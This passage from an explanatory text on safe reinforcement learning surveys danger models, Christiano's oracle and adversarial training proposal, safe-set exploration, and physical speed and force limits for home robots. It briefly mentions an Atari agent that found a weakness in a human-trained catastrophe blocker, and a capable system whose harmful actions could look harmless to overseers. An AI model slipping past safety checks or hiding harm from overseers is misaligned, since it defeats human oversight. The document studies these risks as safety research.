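The remedy again used supervised learning, this time to train a separate network, the danger model, to predict the probability d of a catastrophe within the next few steps. During training, the agent lowered the value of each move by λd, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Half of the danger model's training examples came from the moments before past accidents, however rare accidents had become. On the hill, agents with this penalty stopped dying within 14 attempts. In a pole-balancing task, some failed a few hundred times, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 times for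 the standard agent. In Seaquest, an Atari game, they scored more than the standard agent but died about as often.

The danger model learns from accidents, so it cannot prevent the first ones. Recordings of other agents' accidents might supply its first examples. Either way, engineers have to keep enough examples of danger in its training data as the agent continues to explore.

### Average scores and the worst case

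Supervised learning usually minimises average error, and a rare disaster hardly affects an average. A robot that averages 0.951 per task but injures someone in one of every 100,000 tasks would rank above one that averages 0.950 and never injures anyone.

In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed a model of learning that evaluates an agent separately on its probability of causing a catastrophe and on the reward it earns if it causes none. During training, the engineers can consult an oracle, which could be a person, to decide whether the agent behaved catastrophically in a given record of observations and actions. The record can be invented, so this training can start before the agent has done anything. Once the agent is acting, it has no time to consult the oracle.

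The oracle would supply judgements on situations that have never occurred, which recorded data lack. ReQueST's raters similarly judged imagined clips. With unlimited access to the oracle, engineers could run the agent in every possible environment, give each catastrophic record a reward of −1, retrain the agent, and repeat until they found no more catastrophes. But even with only ten possible observations per step, a 20-step task has 10²⁰ possible sequences of observations. Christiano suggested replacing the full search with an adversary, a second system that learns to generate environments in which the agent fails. He saw serious problems with this and did not think it could work by itself.

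Much depends on the adversary, which would have to find weaknesses in the Blocker before training began. The Road Runner agent found one by chance after 16 million frames. For a physical robot, the invented situations would also have to be realistic, so inaccurate world models would again be a problem.

Christiano assumed that some policy never causes a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. A reader objected that this is a strong assumption if the oracle judges by outcomes, because a child could run into a robot that is standing still. The oracle therefore has to judge the robot's decision, not just the injury. People can judge the decisions of a robot carrying tea, but a much more capable system's harmful actions may look harmless, so Christiano wanted people to judge such a system together with AI systems, as a team more competent than the agent.

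### Exploring inside a safe region

Some recent methods use recorded data to mark out a region that seems safe, then let the agent explore inside it. The safety filters described earlier are one example. In another, the planner itself tries to stay within the region. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward for which

P(violation) ≤ δ

where a violation means breaking a safety rule during an attempt. The choice of δ matters, because even δ = 0.01 allows ten violations on average in 1,000 attempts.

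In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) studied how much and what kind of data such a method needs. Their agent used recordings of runs that reached the goal and of runs that deliberately broke the rules to learn an estimate of which situations break the rules, a world model, and a safe set (the region in which it should stay). It then planned by model predictive control, and the researchers retrained its models on what happened.

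All the tasks involved simple navigation in simulation. When the agent steered a point around a block by setting its velocity, it needed at least 125 demonstrations to earn any reward. Passing through a narrow channel took at least 50. When the agent controlled acceleration instead of velocity, it did not learn reliably with any number of demonstrations the researchers tried.

With too few demonstrations, the agent often failed to reach the goal, and retraining on these failures shrank the safe set. Eventually the agent predicted that every move would be unsafe and stayed at the start, where it did no harm but never completed its task.

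To fix this, Quessy and colleagues discarded the latest 25 attempts when performance was poor. The agent could then learn the first task from 25 demonstrations and the acceleration task from 125. This keeps the safe set open, but it could also discard evidence of a real danger. If a robot has just scalded someone, that attempt should stay in its data even if it earned little reward.

The researchers also compared sources of data, using 200 demonstrations from each. Hand-written controllers produced efficient but similar routes, and agents trained on them did better at first. An exploring agent produced more varied data, which led to slower learning but a larger safe set after 50 further attempts. The exploring agent trained for four million steps and produced the rule-breaking examples by hitting the block. This did no harm in a simulation, but in a real home, gathering the varied data could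 be the most dangerous part of the process. Quessy and colleagues also expected the resources needed to collect data this way to grow steeply with more complex tasks.

### Limits that the robot does not learn

Engineers can also build limits into the machine, such as a maximum speed or force. These apply from the first movement, and further training can't erase them. The energy of a collision is ½mv², so a 4-kilogram arm carries 2 joules at 1 metre per second and 0.125 joules at a quarter of that speed. Slower movement also gives a supervisor more time. If a person needs 0.8 seconds to judge a movement, as in Pong, the arm travels 80 centimetres at the higher speed and 20 at the lower one.

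Physical limits cannot prevent harm that does not depend on speed or force. A robot can tip hot tea over a child slowly and gently, or leave a pan handle sticking over the edge of the stove. Limits can also conflict with the task. The full, wet mug in the earlier example needed a grip of about 15 newtons, so a robot limited to 10 newtons to protect people's fingers would drop it. An emergency stop is safe when the arm is holding a sponge, but it may cause a spill when the arm is holding a drink.

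Engineers could add more rules for such cases, but Cohen and Hutter, as well as Saunders and colleagues, argue that hand-written rules cannot cover every kind of accident in a complex environment. A speed limit can make a robot's collision with a toddler much less harmful, but the robot still has to recognise when a cup is too hot to put down within the child's reach.
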